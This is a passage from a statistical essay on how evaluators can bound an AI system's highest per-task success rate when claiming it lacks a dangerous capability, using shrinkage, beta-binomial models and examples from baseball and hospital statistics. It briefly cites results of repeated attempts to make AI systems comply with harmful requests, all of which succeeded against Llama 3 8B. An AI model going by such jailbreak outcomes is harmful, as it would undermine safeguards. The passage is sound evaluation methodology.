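With an average success rate of 1.5%, the chance that a set of twenty tasks includes one the AI system can do more than half the time could therefore be one in four or practically zero.

Some difficult task sets have a different spread of success rates from the one in the first row. The AI systems in the programming study had average success rates between 31% and 87%, so they could do many of the problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied much harder cases in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used records of Pythia systems, a family of openly available language models, attempting 128 mathematics problems, and of attempts to make leading AI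 systems comply with 159 harmful requests. Most of the success-rate distributions did not extend to 1, and their highest rates were around 0.01 or 0.1.

A long record of failures could come from two kinds of task set. In one, the remaining danger is a single task with a high success rate. In the other, no task has a high rate, but the AI system could eventually succeed at many of them. The upper limit on the highest task success rate should be very different in the two cases, and evidence from one benchmark does not show which case applies to another.

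### Why repeated attempts reveal the lower tail

Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain how an AI system's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. For a single problem with success rate p, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. But earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts, taken across many problems, falls only as a power of k, which is much slower.

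The explanation is that some problems have tiny success rates. After many attempts, the easier problems are almost certain to have at least one success, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest ones. With a beta population distribution, the average probability of k failures is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

when k is large, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The exponent depends only on α, the parameter that controls the density near zero. The parameter β, which controls the density near 1, affects only the constant in front. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a more general version. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b − 1).

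Llama 3 8B, a small system from Meta, was an exception that fits the theory. Attackers eventually got it to comply with every harmful request, so it had no group of extremely resistant requests. With more attempts, the attackers' failure rate fell faster than any power law.

Kazdan and colleagues tested how well a beta-binomial model predicts pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They fitted the model to results from small budgets of attempts, in one comparison 10,000 shared among all the problems, and checked its predictions against results from 10,000 attempts on each problem. The model was at least as accurate as earlier methods for every AI system, value of k and budget they tried. This is good evidence that it works for pass@k.

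A fit can predict pass@50, the average probability of at least one success in 50 attempts, almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the tasks with the highest success rates, so an accurate prediction is not evidence about the highest task rate. If every success rate above 0.25 in any population of tasks were lowered to 0.25, pass@50 would change by less than 0.75^50, which is less than one in a million. At ten attempts the change could be as large as 0.056, but only if nearly all the tasks had rates above 0.25. If just one task in twenty did, the change would be at most 0.003.

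Researchers disagree about where the distribution of task success rates should end. Because many observed distributions stopped well short of 1, Schaeffer and colleagues added a scale parameter for the highest possible rate and found that they needed it for a good fit. According to Kazdan and colleagues, the earlier method estimates this parameter as the highest observed rate times (b + 1)/b, where b is the number of attempts per problem. They say the formula has no principled basis and report that including the parameter did not improve their predictions of pass@k.

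That parameter is close to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to measure, so its irrelevance to pass@k is no reason to drop it. But the formula can't serve as an upper limit. It gives 0.33 for data set A, little more than half the single-task limit of 0.607, and zero for data set C.

The choice of target also affects where the attempts go. Kazdan and colleagues derive the allocation that would minimise the variance of a simple pass@k estimator if the true rates were known:

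number of attempts ∝ √(p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1))

For k = 100, this peaks at a success rate of 0.005 and is practically zero at 0.25. Their sampling strategy likewise allocates attempts to the hardest problems, since knowing whether an easy problem has a rate of 0.25 or 0.75 would add almost nothing to the pass@k estimate. An evaluator bounding the highest task rate would want to know which it is. In data set A, the pass@k strategy would move attempts away from task T, although more attempts at T would narrow the range for the highest rate most.

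### Adding a separate group of impossible tasks

A beta distribution with a small α puts many tasks very close to zero but none at exactly zero. Zero inflation adds a separate group of tasks that the AI system can never do. A task belongs to that group with probability π, and otherwise its rate comes from a beta distribution. The probability of no successes in n attempts becomes

P(0) = π + (1 − π) · B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

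*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies empirical Bayes estimates on three sets of coding tasks. It found explicit zero inflation "particularly informative" where many success rates were at or near zero. This paper, too, estimates pass@k for the whole data set.

Zero inflation could also affect the estimate of the highest rate. In an ordinary beta-binomial model, α and β must account for both hopeless and solvable tasks, so each additional hopeless task changes what the model implies about the solvable ones. With zero inflation, π can account for most of the hopeless tasks, and α and β describe the remaining tasks.

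For data set A, the best zero-inflated fit puts about 5% of tasks at a success rate of 0.29 and the rest at zero. Its likelihood is a little over twice that of the best ordinary beta fit, which is only weak evidence in its favour. The beta fit puts 0.6% of tasks above a rate of 0.5, while the zero-inflated fit puts none there because its estimate for solvable tasks is based only on task T's three successes. Verine and colleagues have data on many more solvable tasks.

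Zero inflation doesn't help with data set C. The likelihood is highest when every task is impossible, so the estimated upper limit is again zero.

### Testing the upper tail

The share of problems that an AI system passes on all five runs does respond to the upper tail, because it depends mostly on success rates near 1. Zhou and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to half the problems and used it to predict this share for the other half, repeating this with 50 random splits per system. The average error was 7.9 percentage points. Using the share observed in the first half as the prediction gave an average error of 7.7 points, so the beta distribution did not improve this prediction.

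Averaged over the splits, the predictions were off by only 1.6 points, so there was little systematic error. But this is a limited test of the upper tail, because most of the AI systems passed more than a third of the problems on every run, which left many high rates to fit. The test shows that a beta distribution can describe how common high-rate tasks are when there are many of them, but not that one fitted to 19 unsolved tasks and one partly solved task would estimate the highest rate accurately.

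The pass^k score from the reliability framework has a direct mathematical connection to the highest task rate. The sum of p_i^k over M tasks is at least as large as its biggest term, so

highest task rate ≤ (M · pass^k)^(1/k)

where pass^k is the true average over the M tasks. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches the highest rate itself. But an evaluator has only an estimate of pass^k, and with ten attempts per task that estimate is zero for every k unless some task has at least k successes. In data set C, the formula would give a limit of zero after 200 failures, as empirical Bayes did. A usable limit would have to include the uncertainty in pass^k, which again comes down to how high the rate on an unsolved task could be.

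Kazdan and colleagues also tested their sampling strategy on simulated task sets, where it did especially well when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones. In one example, one problem had a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and the others had rates between 0.1 and 0.3. The important case for bounding the highest task rate is the reverse, with one solvable task among many hopeless ones.

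## When pooling pulls a solvable task toward the average

Data sets A and B could both come from an AI system that can do task T and none of the other nineteen tasks. Partial pooling lowers the estimate for task T only from 0.30 to 0.25 in data set A, but from 0.10 to 0.005 in data set B.

### What one more success can do

Both estimates come from maximum likelihood. If the other 19 tasks have no successes, the estimate for task T depends on its own count like this:

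| Successes on task T | Observed rate | Fitted concentration | Estimate for task T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (data set B) | 0.10 | infinite | 0.005 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 10 (data set A) | 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.25 |

The second success raises the estimate nearly thirty-fold. A single success can't show that the tasks differ, but two on the same task can. If all twenty tasks had the same success rate, two successes would fall on the same task only 4.5% of the time.

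Whether pooling pulls a solvable task's estimate toward the average therefore depends partly on luck. Suppose task T has a true success rate of 0.2 and the AI system cannot do the other tasks. In 38% of evaluations, the system succeeds at T at most once, and the estimate for T is 0.005 or zero. With a true rate of 0.3, this still happens in 15% of evaluations.

The counts also provide little information about the concentration, which is not apparent from the single best fit. The next table lists several concentrations with their likelihoods as a share of the maximum and the resulting estimates for task T. Each row uses the population mean that fits best at that concentration.

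| Concentration | A: share of maximum likelihood | A: estimate for task T | B: share of maximum likelihood | B: estimate for task T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.070 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.021 |
| infinite | 0.009 | 0.015 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

An approximate 95% interval commonly includes every value whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum. In data set A, this interval includes concentrations up to about 32, which give estimates for task T from 0.08 to 0.30. In data set B, it includes all concentrations above about 0.2, which give estimates from 0.005 to almost 0.10.

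Successes on other tasks can also lower the estimate for task T. Take data set A and add one success on each of five other tasks, so that the AI system has 8 successes in 200 attempts instead of 3. Task T still has three successes in ten, but its maximum likelihood estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.12. The extra successes raise the average that task T shrinks toward, from 0.015 to 0.04. But they also make task T look less unusual, and the fitted concentration rises from 1.9 to about 24, which has a much larger effect. (Before any results are in, a success on one task can only raise the estimate for another. That no longer holds once one task stands out.)

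Adding hopeless tasks distorts the estimate much less. With 199 of them instead of 19, the estimate for task T would hardly change, because a beta distribution with a small α already puts nearly all success rates close to zero. Pooling therefore lowers the estimate for a solvable task more when the AI system solves the other tasks occasionally than when it never solves them.

### Why the best score is usually too high

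Shrinking the best result makes sense because chance can raise it well above the task's true rate. Suppose all twenty tasks have a true rate of 0.1 and each is attempted ten times. The highest observed rate would be 0.30 on average, three times the true rate. The best task would typically show three successes in ten, as in data set A.

On average, the largest observed rate either equals the highest true rate or exceeds it. The largest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate on the task with the highest true rate, and the observed rate on that task is correct on average. If task T is the only task the AI system can do, no other task can beat it by luck, and there is no bias. If many tasks have similar rates, the bias is large, and the top-scoring task may not be the one with the highest true rate. In that case, its true rate is even further below its score than the highest true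 rate is.

If the population distribution is right, shrinkage corrects this bias exactly. In a population with a mean of 0.1 and a concentration of 20, tasks with three successes in ten attempts have true rates that average 0.167, which is also the beta-binomial model's estimate. The estimate already allows for how rare high rates are, so picking a task because of its score doesn't bias it.

In data set A, the results on the other nineteen tasks make luck a poor explanation for the three successes. If every task had a success rate of 0.1, the chance that all 190 attempts on those nineteen would fail is about 2 in a billion. Reporting the raw 0.30 would be a much worse mistake if most of the other tasks had a success or two.

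### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known demonstration of shrinkage uses batting averages, the share of a player's at-bats that end in a hit. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the first 45 at-bats of 18 players in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Each player batted between 70 and 586 more times, so Efron and Morris could check each prediction against something close to his true average. The Stan developers' case study models the same early records.

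They chose Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter and they wanted at least one extreme case, which they expected their method to handle less well. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

Their method converts the averages to a scale on which chance variation is about the same for everyone, and then shrinks each player toward the group average. A player's own record gets a weight of 0.209, equivalent to a concentration of about 170 in a beta-binomial model. The results for five of the players were:

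| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.281 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |

Shrinkage reduced the total squared error, measured on the converted scale, from 17.56 to 5.01, and it improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. All eight players who started above the group average of 0.265 finished lower than they started. Frank Howard's shrunk estimate was almost exactly right. Jay Johnstone's 0.333 start did not reflect unusual talent. He finished even below his shrunk estimate, so the method did not shrink his average enough.

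Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage did worse than the raw average. His early average was 0.054 too high and his shrunk estimate was 0.056 too low, a slightly larger error. The two errors add about equally to total squared error, but only the underestimate matters to someone who needs an upper bound on how good the best hitter is. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, reanalysed the data with heavier-tailed population distributions, which raised Clemente's estimate to as much as 0.314.

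The shrunk estimates are also too close together to be a good guide to the highest average among the players, even though each can be a sensible guess for its own player. The highest estimate is Clemente's 0.290, but four of the 18 players finished above that. One was Thurman Munson, whose early average was the second lowest. Shrinkage moved his estimate in the right direction but left it 0.072 too low, the largest error for any player.

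For an AI system, the equivalent of the rest of the season is a new set of attempts at the task with the best score. If the evaluator fixes the number of new attempts in advance and counts only those, the selection bias disappears and the evaluator doesn't need a population distribution.

### What the argument for shrinkage assumes

The baseball result rests on a theorem that Charles Stein discovered and later developed with Willard James. Suppose that an analyst has one normally distributed measurement for each of at least four quantities, all with the same known variance. Shrinking the measurements toward their average by the right data-dependent amount then gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. The quantities can even be unrelated. In the form that Efron and Morris use for k measurements X_i with variance 1 and average X̄, the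 estimate is

X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V) · (X_i − X̄), where V = Σ (X_i − X̄)²

An evaluator with ten attempts per task can't apply this theorem directly. Efron and Morris wanted at least 30 at-bats per player so that the counts would be roughly normal, and success counts near zero are not. For binomial counts, shrinkage can't be guaranteed to reduce the total error. If the AI system always solves task T and never solves the others, every observed rate is exactly right, so any shrinkage increases the total error.

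For success rates, the case for shrinkage therefore depends on the beta-binomial model and has three premises:

- The tasks are exchangeable, so one population distribution can serve for all of them.
- That distribution is a beta distribution, and the counts are enough to estimate it.
- An error of a given size matters equally on every task and in either direction.

If all three conditions hold, the posterior mean is the best available estimate for each task, and an evaluator who reports the raw rates loses accuracy with no benefit in return. Each condition is harder to justify when the claim is about the highest task rate.

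### Exchangeability and the dispute over Hospital Compare

Clemente's case violates the first premise. Efron and Morris note that his record in other years showed he was an exceptionally good hitter, so nobody who knew that record would have agreed to swap his label with Johnstone's before the season.

A long dispute about American hospitals shows what can happen when analysts leave out such knowledge. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, published death rates for individual hospitals on a website called Hospital Compare. These included the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days, which was about 15% nationally. The heart-attack rates came from a logit-normal model that adjusted for how ill the patients were and used a single population distribution for all hospitals. The model moved the rates of hospitals that treated only a few heart attacks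 a year almost all the way to the national average.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that this method significantly underestimated death rates at small-volume hospitals. Earlier research had usually found higher death rates at such hospitals, but the model did not include patient volume, so it could not use that pattern. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) asked whether the average risk reported for small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption", and concluded that it was a mistake.

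They point out that no single small hospital has enough patients to show that its estimate is wrong, but small hospitals as a group do. They therefore fitted several models to two years of data and predicted deaths in the next six months. They also compared 1,302 patients at the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack patients (at most 23 each in three years) with 6,510 similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

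| | Death rate at small hospitals | Death rate of similar patients at large hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted with one population mean | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a mean that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The single-population model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points between small and large hospitals, but the actual gap was 8.5 points. Letting the population mean depend on hospital volume removed nearly all of the error. The revised model still shrinks its estimates, but it moves a small hospital's rate toward the rates of other small hospitals.

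The defenders of shrinkage also had a strong argument. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a review of the method written for Medicare on behalf of a committee of statistical societies, describes a hospital that admits only two heart-attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate is very likely between 5% and 25%, so publishing any of those three figures would be misleading. Without shrinkage, hospitals with extreme rates one year would also tend to look much less extreme the next, just because their luck had changed.

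Ash and colleagues, however, made it a top priority to consider targets that depend on features of the hospital, rather than defending the single national target. They were more cautious about volume, because it can result from good care as well as cause it, and because low volume may mean that the adjustment for patients' illnesses is inadequate. Both sides agreed that small hospitals' rates need shrinking, and that the choice of target deserves as much attention as the amount of shrinkage.

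The hospital argument is weaker for AI evaluations. The committee could say in advance that a true death rate would almost certainly be between 5% and 25%. Evaluators of an AI system have no such range for a new task, since success rates near 0% and 100% are common on some benchmarks. Moving an observed 50% toward the average is safe if the true rate can't be far from the average, but much riskier if it could be 90%.

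The other difference is that volume explains the rates of a whole group of hospitals, while an inability claim can fail because of one task. Even with volume as a covariate, the model would have pulled the estimated rate for an exceptionally dangerous small hospital toward the average for small hospitals. The group check by George and colleagues would have missed this error. In data set A, complete pooling predicts three successes in the next 200 attempts. If task T has a true rate of 0.3 and the AI system cannot do the others, this prediction is exactly right on average, even though the estimate for task T is twenty times too low. Adding up predictions can reveal a bad estimate only if the evaluator already knows which tasks to add up.

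### The shape of the population

Even if the tasks are exchangeable, the right estimate for task T depends on details of the population that we can't learn from twenty tasks. The two populations described earlier fit the mean and variance of data set A equally well. In the first, every solvable task has a rate of 0.24, so a task with three successes in ten attempts must have that rate. In the second, 0.4% of tasks have a rate of 0.9 and the rest have a rate of about 0.011. Three successes in ten would be very unlikely for a task with a rate of 0.9, so the task almost certainly has the lower rate, and the best estimate is about 0.01.

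A beta distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.23 in both cases, which is about right for the first population and far too high for the second. But the dangerous tasks in the second population are those with a rate of 0.9, and the beta-based estimate for these averages 0.68. The beta distribution therefore overestimates some tasks' rates and underestimates the rates of the tasks that matter most. Morris's result that the shape hardly matters holds because it averages these errors over all tasks.

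Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that methods of this kind can do well on total error and still "fail spectacularly" for some individuals. In one of their examples, with normally distributed data, the analyst assumes that every true value is either −2 or 2. The estimate then stays between −2 and 2 however large the measurement is, so the expected squared error grows without limit as the true value moves further outside that range. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the possible error is smaller, but it has the same cause. A population distribution that makes high rates almost impossible will pull the estimate down even when the evidence supports a high rate.

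### Whose errors count

Total squared error weights all tasks equally, so a method can lower it by improving many estimates slightly even if it makes one much worse. Morris states that Stein's guarantee does not hold for individual quantities. Efron and Morris report that, with k quantities, the expected squared error for one of them can be as much as k/4 times its value without shrinkage, or five times for twenty quantities. They also give distrust of total squared error as one reason statisticians had been slow to adopt the method.

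The size of the mistake depends on how unusual the task is. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, show for normal data that the expected error grows with the square of the distance between a quantity and the average of all of them. The same is true of success rates. With a fixed weight w on a task's own record, a population mean μ and n attempts, the expected squared error for a task with true rate p is

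w² · p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² · (p − μ)²

The first term is the error due to chance, which shrinkage reduces. The second is the error that shrinkage introduces, which is tiny for a task near the average and large for one far from it.

As an example, suppose that nineteen tasks have a true rate of 0.02 and task T has a rate of 0.3. The population mean is then 0.034. With ten attempts per task, the expected errors are:

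| | No pooling | Concentration 8 | Concentration 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error, all 20 tasks | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| Squared error for task T | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Average estimate for task T | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

A concentration of 8, which is close to the value that minimises total error, cuts that error by 44% compared with no pooling and slightly reduces the squared error for task T. But the average estimate for task T falls from 0.30 to 0.18, because shrinkage replaces errors in both directions with a consistent underestimate. With a concentration of 20, the total error is still about a third lower than without pooling, but the error for task T is 61% higher.

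An evaluator could change the definition of a costly error instead. Pericchi and Perez start from a standard result in decision theory. If errors on a task with rate p have a weight v(p), the best estimate is

E[v(p) · p] / E[v(p)]

where both averages are over the posterior for that task. Suppose that errors matter in proportion to the true rate, so that v(p) = p. With the maximum likelihood fit to data set A, the estimate for task T rises from 0.25 to 0.31, slightly above its observed rate. The estimate for each never-solved task goes up from 0.002 to 0.08, because a small chance of a high rate now counts for much more.

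The loss can also depend on the direction of the error. If an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is the 95th percentile of the posterior. This is the usual Bayesian upper limit, so an evaluator who reports it is already treating underestimates as worse than overestimates.

But weighting errors differently doesn't help if the posterior leaves out the dangerous possibilities. In data set B, the empirical Bayes posterior has no spread, so the weighted estimate stays at 0.005 however heavily the evaluator weights underestimates. To get a higher estimate, the evaluator has to keep some probability on populations in which the tasks have different success rates.

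## Bounding the maximum for tested and for untested tasks

An evaluator who allows for differences between tasks still has to decide whether to bound the highest success rate among the tested tasks or among untested ones. The two bounds depend on the evidence in different ways, and evaluators can easily confuse both with simpler numbers that the statistical model also produces.

### Four quantities

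The examples here use a fixed Beta(1, 19) population distribution, which has a mean of 0.05 and a concentration of 20. A task with ten failures then has a Beta(1, 29) posterior, and task T in data set A, with three successes, has a Beta(4, 26) posterior. The results are:

| Quantity | Data set A | Data set B | Data set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest posterior mean | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| Highest rate among the 20 tested tasks, 95% bound | 0.250 | 0.194 | 0.186 |
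| Highest rate among 20 untested tasks, 95% bound | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 95th percentile of the population | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

The largest posterior mean is the best guess for the task with the best record. The second row gives an upper bound on the highest true rate in the tested set, whichever task has it. The third row does the same for 20 new tasks from the same population. The last row gives the rate that 95% of all tasks in the population stay below, 0.146. It does not bound the maximum of a set of tasks, because if 20 tasks are drawn from this population, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a higher rate.

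Lee, Che and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Estimation of Site-Specific Effects and their Distribution in Multisite Trials*, make the same distinction between the sites in an experiment and the population they came from. They study only the sites in the experiment, because 30 to 40 sites may be too few to describe the population precisely even if every site's effect is known exactly. An evaluator may not be able to consider only the tested tasks. If the claim is that an AI system cannot carry out any attack of a certain kind, most of the relevant tasks are untested.

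### Why the largest posterior mean is too low

The highest true rate is at least as large as any task's true rate, so its expected value is at least as large as the largest posterior mean. In data set C, every task has a posterior mean of 0.033, but the expected value of the highest of the 20 rates is 0.116, because at least one task's true rate is likely to be well above its posterior mean, though we don't know which.

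The same thing happens to the whole set of estimates. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) presents a theorem by Thomas Louis and Malay Ghosh that posterior means vary less than the true values are expected to vary under the model, unless the data leave no uncertainty about the differences between the true values. In data set A, the posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.022, while the standard deviation expected for the true rates is about 0.040.

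One remedy, constrained Bayes, stretches the posterior means away from their average until they have the expected spread. Each distance from the average is multiplied by

ω = √(1 + average posterior variance / variance of the posterior means)

In data set A, ω is 1.86, which raises the estimate for task T from 0.133 to 0.215. This overestimates the highest rate, whose expected value is 0.153. The method matches only the mean and variance, and according to the thesis it can do badly when the distribution is strongly skewed, as it is here. In data set C it fails completely, because the posterior means are all equal and have no spread to increase.

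Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple-goal estimates in two-stage hierarchical models*, proposed a better solution. They wanted estimates that would serve three purposes: guessing each value, ranking the values and describing their distribution. No set of estimates can be the best for all three, so they gave priority to the distribution and the ranks. For K tasks, the method has three steps:

1. Average the tasks' posterior distribution functions to get Ḡ(t), the expected share of tasks with a rate of at most t.
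2. Rank the tasks by their expected rank under the posterior.
3. Give the task with rank R the value of t at which Ḡ(t) = (2R − 1)/(2K).

With 20 tasks, the top-ranked one gets the 97.5% point of the averaged distribution. The result is close to the expected highest rate in all three data sets:

| Estimate | Data set A | Data set B | Data set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest posterior mean | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
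| Largest triple-goal estimate | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Expected value of the highest rate | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.116 |

All the tasks in data set C have the same expected rank, so the choice of which task gets 0.119 is arbitrary, and the number makes sense only as a description of the whole set. Lee (2026) makes the related point in *The Geometry of Informativeness* that when the method attaches ranks to the values, it changes only their labels, not their distribution.

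Triple-goal estimates correct the understatement, but they are still point estimates. Under the model for data set A, the highest rate has a substantial chance of being above 0.152. To bound the highest rate, an evaluator needs its full posterior distribution.

### The highest rate among tested tasks

If α and β are known, the posteriors for different tasks are independent. The highest rate is at most t exactly when every task's rate is at most t, so the probabilities multiply:

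P(highest tested rate ≤ t | counts, α, β) = ∏ F(t; α + s_i, β + n_i − s_i)

Here F(t; a, b) is the distribution function of a Beta(a, b), which gives the probability of a value up to t. For a Beta(1, b) it is simply 1 − (1 − t)^b. The 95% bound is the t at which the product reaches 0.95. For data set C the equation is

(1 − (1 − t)^29)^20 = 0.95

and its solution is 0.186. In data set A, one of the 20 factors comes from task T's Beta(4, 26) posterior. At t = 0.25 that factor is 0.9545 and the other nineteen together are 0.9955, so the product is 0.950. Nearly all the remaining risk is on task T, whose own 95% point is 0.246.

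In data set C, by contrast, each task's own 95% point is only 0.098. The probability that all 20 rates are below this value is 0.95^20, or 36%, so it is not a 95% bound on the highest rate. This is consistent with the earlier result that the largest single-task limit needs no correction, because that result was about repeated tests of an AI system with fixed success rates, where only the limit for the task with the highest rate matters. A posterior describes uncertainty about the rates after one particular set of counts. Any of the 20 tasks might have the highest rate, so the chance that at least one rate exceeds a given value is greater than the chance for any single task.

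The posterior bound therefore includes a penalty for the number of tasks. It is still lower than the no-pooling limit in every data set, at 0.250, 0.194 and 0.186 compared with 0.607, 0.394 and 0.259. The whole reduction comes from the Beta(1, 19) assumption, and other priors give very different results. In data set A, the bound is below task T's observed rate of 0.30, so an evaluator should use it only if they believe this population distribution and accept that the system was lucky on task T.

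The same calculation gives only a 59% probability that task T has the highest underlying success rate in data set A. The other nineteen tasks have no successes, but there are many of them and any one could have a higher rate than T. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) warns that even the best possible ranks can perform poorly in practice, and advises analysts always to report how reliable the ranks are. An evaluator who bounds only task T's rate because it has the best record would ignore the 41% probability that another task has the highest rate.

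### Averaging over α and β

If α and β are uncertain, the product formula holds for each possible pair, and the evaluator averages the products over their posterior:

P(highest tested rate ≤ t | counts) = ∫∫ [∏ F(t; α + s_i, β + n_i − s_i)] p(α, β | counts) dα dβ

The order matters because the tasks are independent when α and β are fixed, but not after averaging over them. If the population has more high rates than the evaluator thought, every task is more likely to have a high rate.

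Simulation is usually the easiest way to calculate the average:

1. Draw one pair (α, β) from its posterior.
2. For each tested task, draw a rate from Beta(α + s_i, β + n_i − s_i) and record the largest.
3. With the same α and β, draw M rates from Beta(α, β) for the untested tasks and record the largest.
4. Repeat many thousands of times. The 95th percentile of each list of recorded maxima is the bound.

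The Stan case study estimates event probabilities and ranks the baseball players in much the same way. An evaluator can also estimate the probability that a task has the highest success rate by calculating the share of draws in which it does. Calculating a percentile for each task across all the draws and then taking the largest is a mistake.

An example with two possible populations shows how much the dependence between tasks can matter. Suppose that after the results, Beta(1, 199) has a probability of 97% and Beta(1, 19) has 3%. The 95% bound on the highest success rate among 20 untested tasks is 0.034. If the evaluator first averaged the distribution for one task and then treated the 20 tasks as independent, the bound would be 0.121. In the correct calculation, all 20 tasks come from the same population, so Beta(1, 19) adds at most 3 percentage points to the probability that the highest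 rate exceeds the bound, which is less than the 5% allowed. The incorrect calculation gives each task a separate 3% chance of coming from Beta(1, 19).

For untested tasks, ignoring the dependence can never make the bound too low, because the average of F(t)^M is at least as large as the Mth power of the average of F(t). The correct bound is lower, but reporting it at only one level can hide a serious risk. In this example the 95% bound is 0.034 and the 99% bound is 0.186. An evaluator who reported only the 95% bound would leave out a 3% chance of a population in which rates near 0.2 are quite ordinary. Reporting the bound at two or three levels would reveal this.

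### The highest rate among untested tasks

An untested task has no attempts of its own, so its distribution is the population distribution. For M such tasks and known α and β,

P(highest untested rate ≤ t | α, β) = F(t; α, β)^M

This is why the 0.270 in the first table is the same for all three data sets. Because α and β are fixed in advance, the results on the tested tasks don't change it. A hyperprior would let those results change it, but only by changing which values of α and β are plausible.

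The bound also rises with the number of untested tasks:

| Untested tasks (M) | 95% bound on the highest rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 0.270 |
| 100 | 0.329 |
| 1,000 | 0.405 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.587 |

To bound the highest of M tasks, the evaluator needs the rate that only about one task in 19.5 × M exceeds. That is one task in 390 for 20 tasks, and about one in 19,500 for a thousand. A test of 20 tasks provides almost no direct evidence about events this rare. The numbers in the table grow slowly because the success rates were assumed to follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a thin upper tail.

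If 1% of the Beta(1, 19) population were replaced with tasks that have a success rate of 0.9, a set of 20 tasks would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them, so the 95% bound for 20 untested tasks would rise from 0.270 to 0.9. Data set C provides little evidence for one population over the other, because its likelihood under the second is 82% of its likelihood under the first. Yet the bound for the tested tasks stays at 0.186. A task with a success rate of 0.9 has a one in ten billion chance of failing all ten attempts, so the results rule out such tasks only in the tested set.

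When every attempt fails, the likelihood depends only on the population average of (1 − p)^10, the chance of ten failures on a random task. Very different populations can have the same average. If every task has a success rate of 0.001, the chance of 200 failures is 82%. It is also 82% if the AI system always solves 1% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The 95% bound on the highest success rate among another 20 tasks is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

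### What more tasks and more attempts can reveal

Testing more tasks would help, but with ten attempts each it still would not fully determine the population. The share of tasks with s successes in n attempts is the average of C(n, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(n − s) over the population. Multiplied out, this expression has no power of p above p^n, so the counts depend on the population only through its first n moments, the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. Two populations with the same first n moments give the same probability to any set of counts, however many tasks the evaluator tests.

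Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, used this fact to prove a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method for estimating the population. They measured error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which task rates would have to shift to turn the estimated population into the true one. For any method, the expected error is above 1/(4n) for some population. With ten attempts per task, this bound is 0.025, even with a million tasks.

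The proof uses pairs of populations that share their first n moments. For n = 10, one such pair has an earth mover's distance of 1/11, or about 0.09. In one population, 9% of the tasks have a success rate of 1, while in the other no task has a rate above 0.980, so the counts could never show whether the AI system solves any task every time.

That difference is small for the highest rate itself. A large difference is much easier to detect when there are enough tasks. The two populations compared earlier, one with 6% of tasks at a rate of 0.24 and the other with 0.4% at 0.9, have matching means and variances, so a test with two attempts per task could not distinguish them. A test with ten attempts per task could, given enough tasks, because about one task in 340 in the second population would have nine or ten successes. But a set of 20 tasks has a 94% chance of containing no such result, so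 at that size the shortage of tasks is a bigger obstacle than the missing moments.

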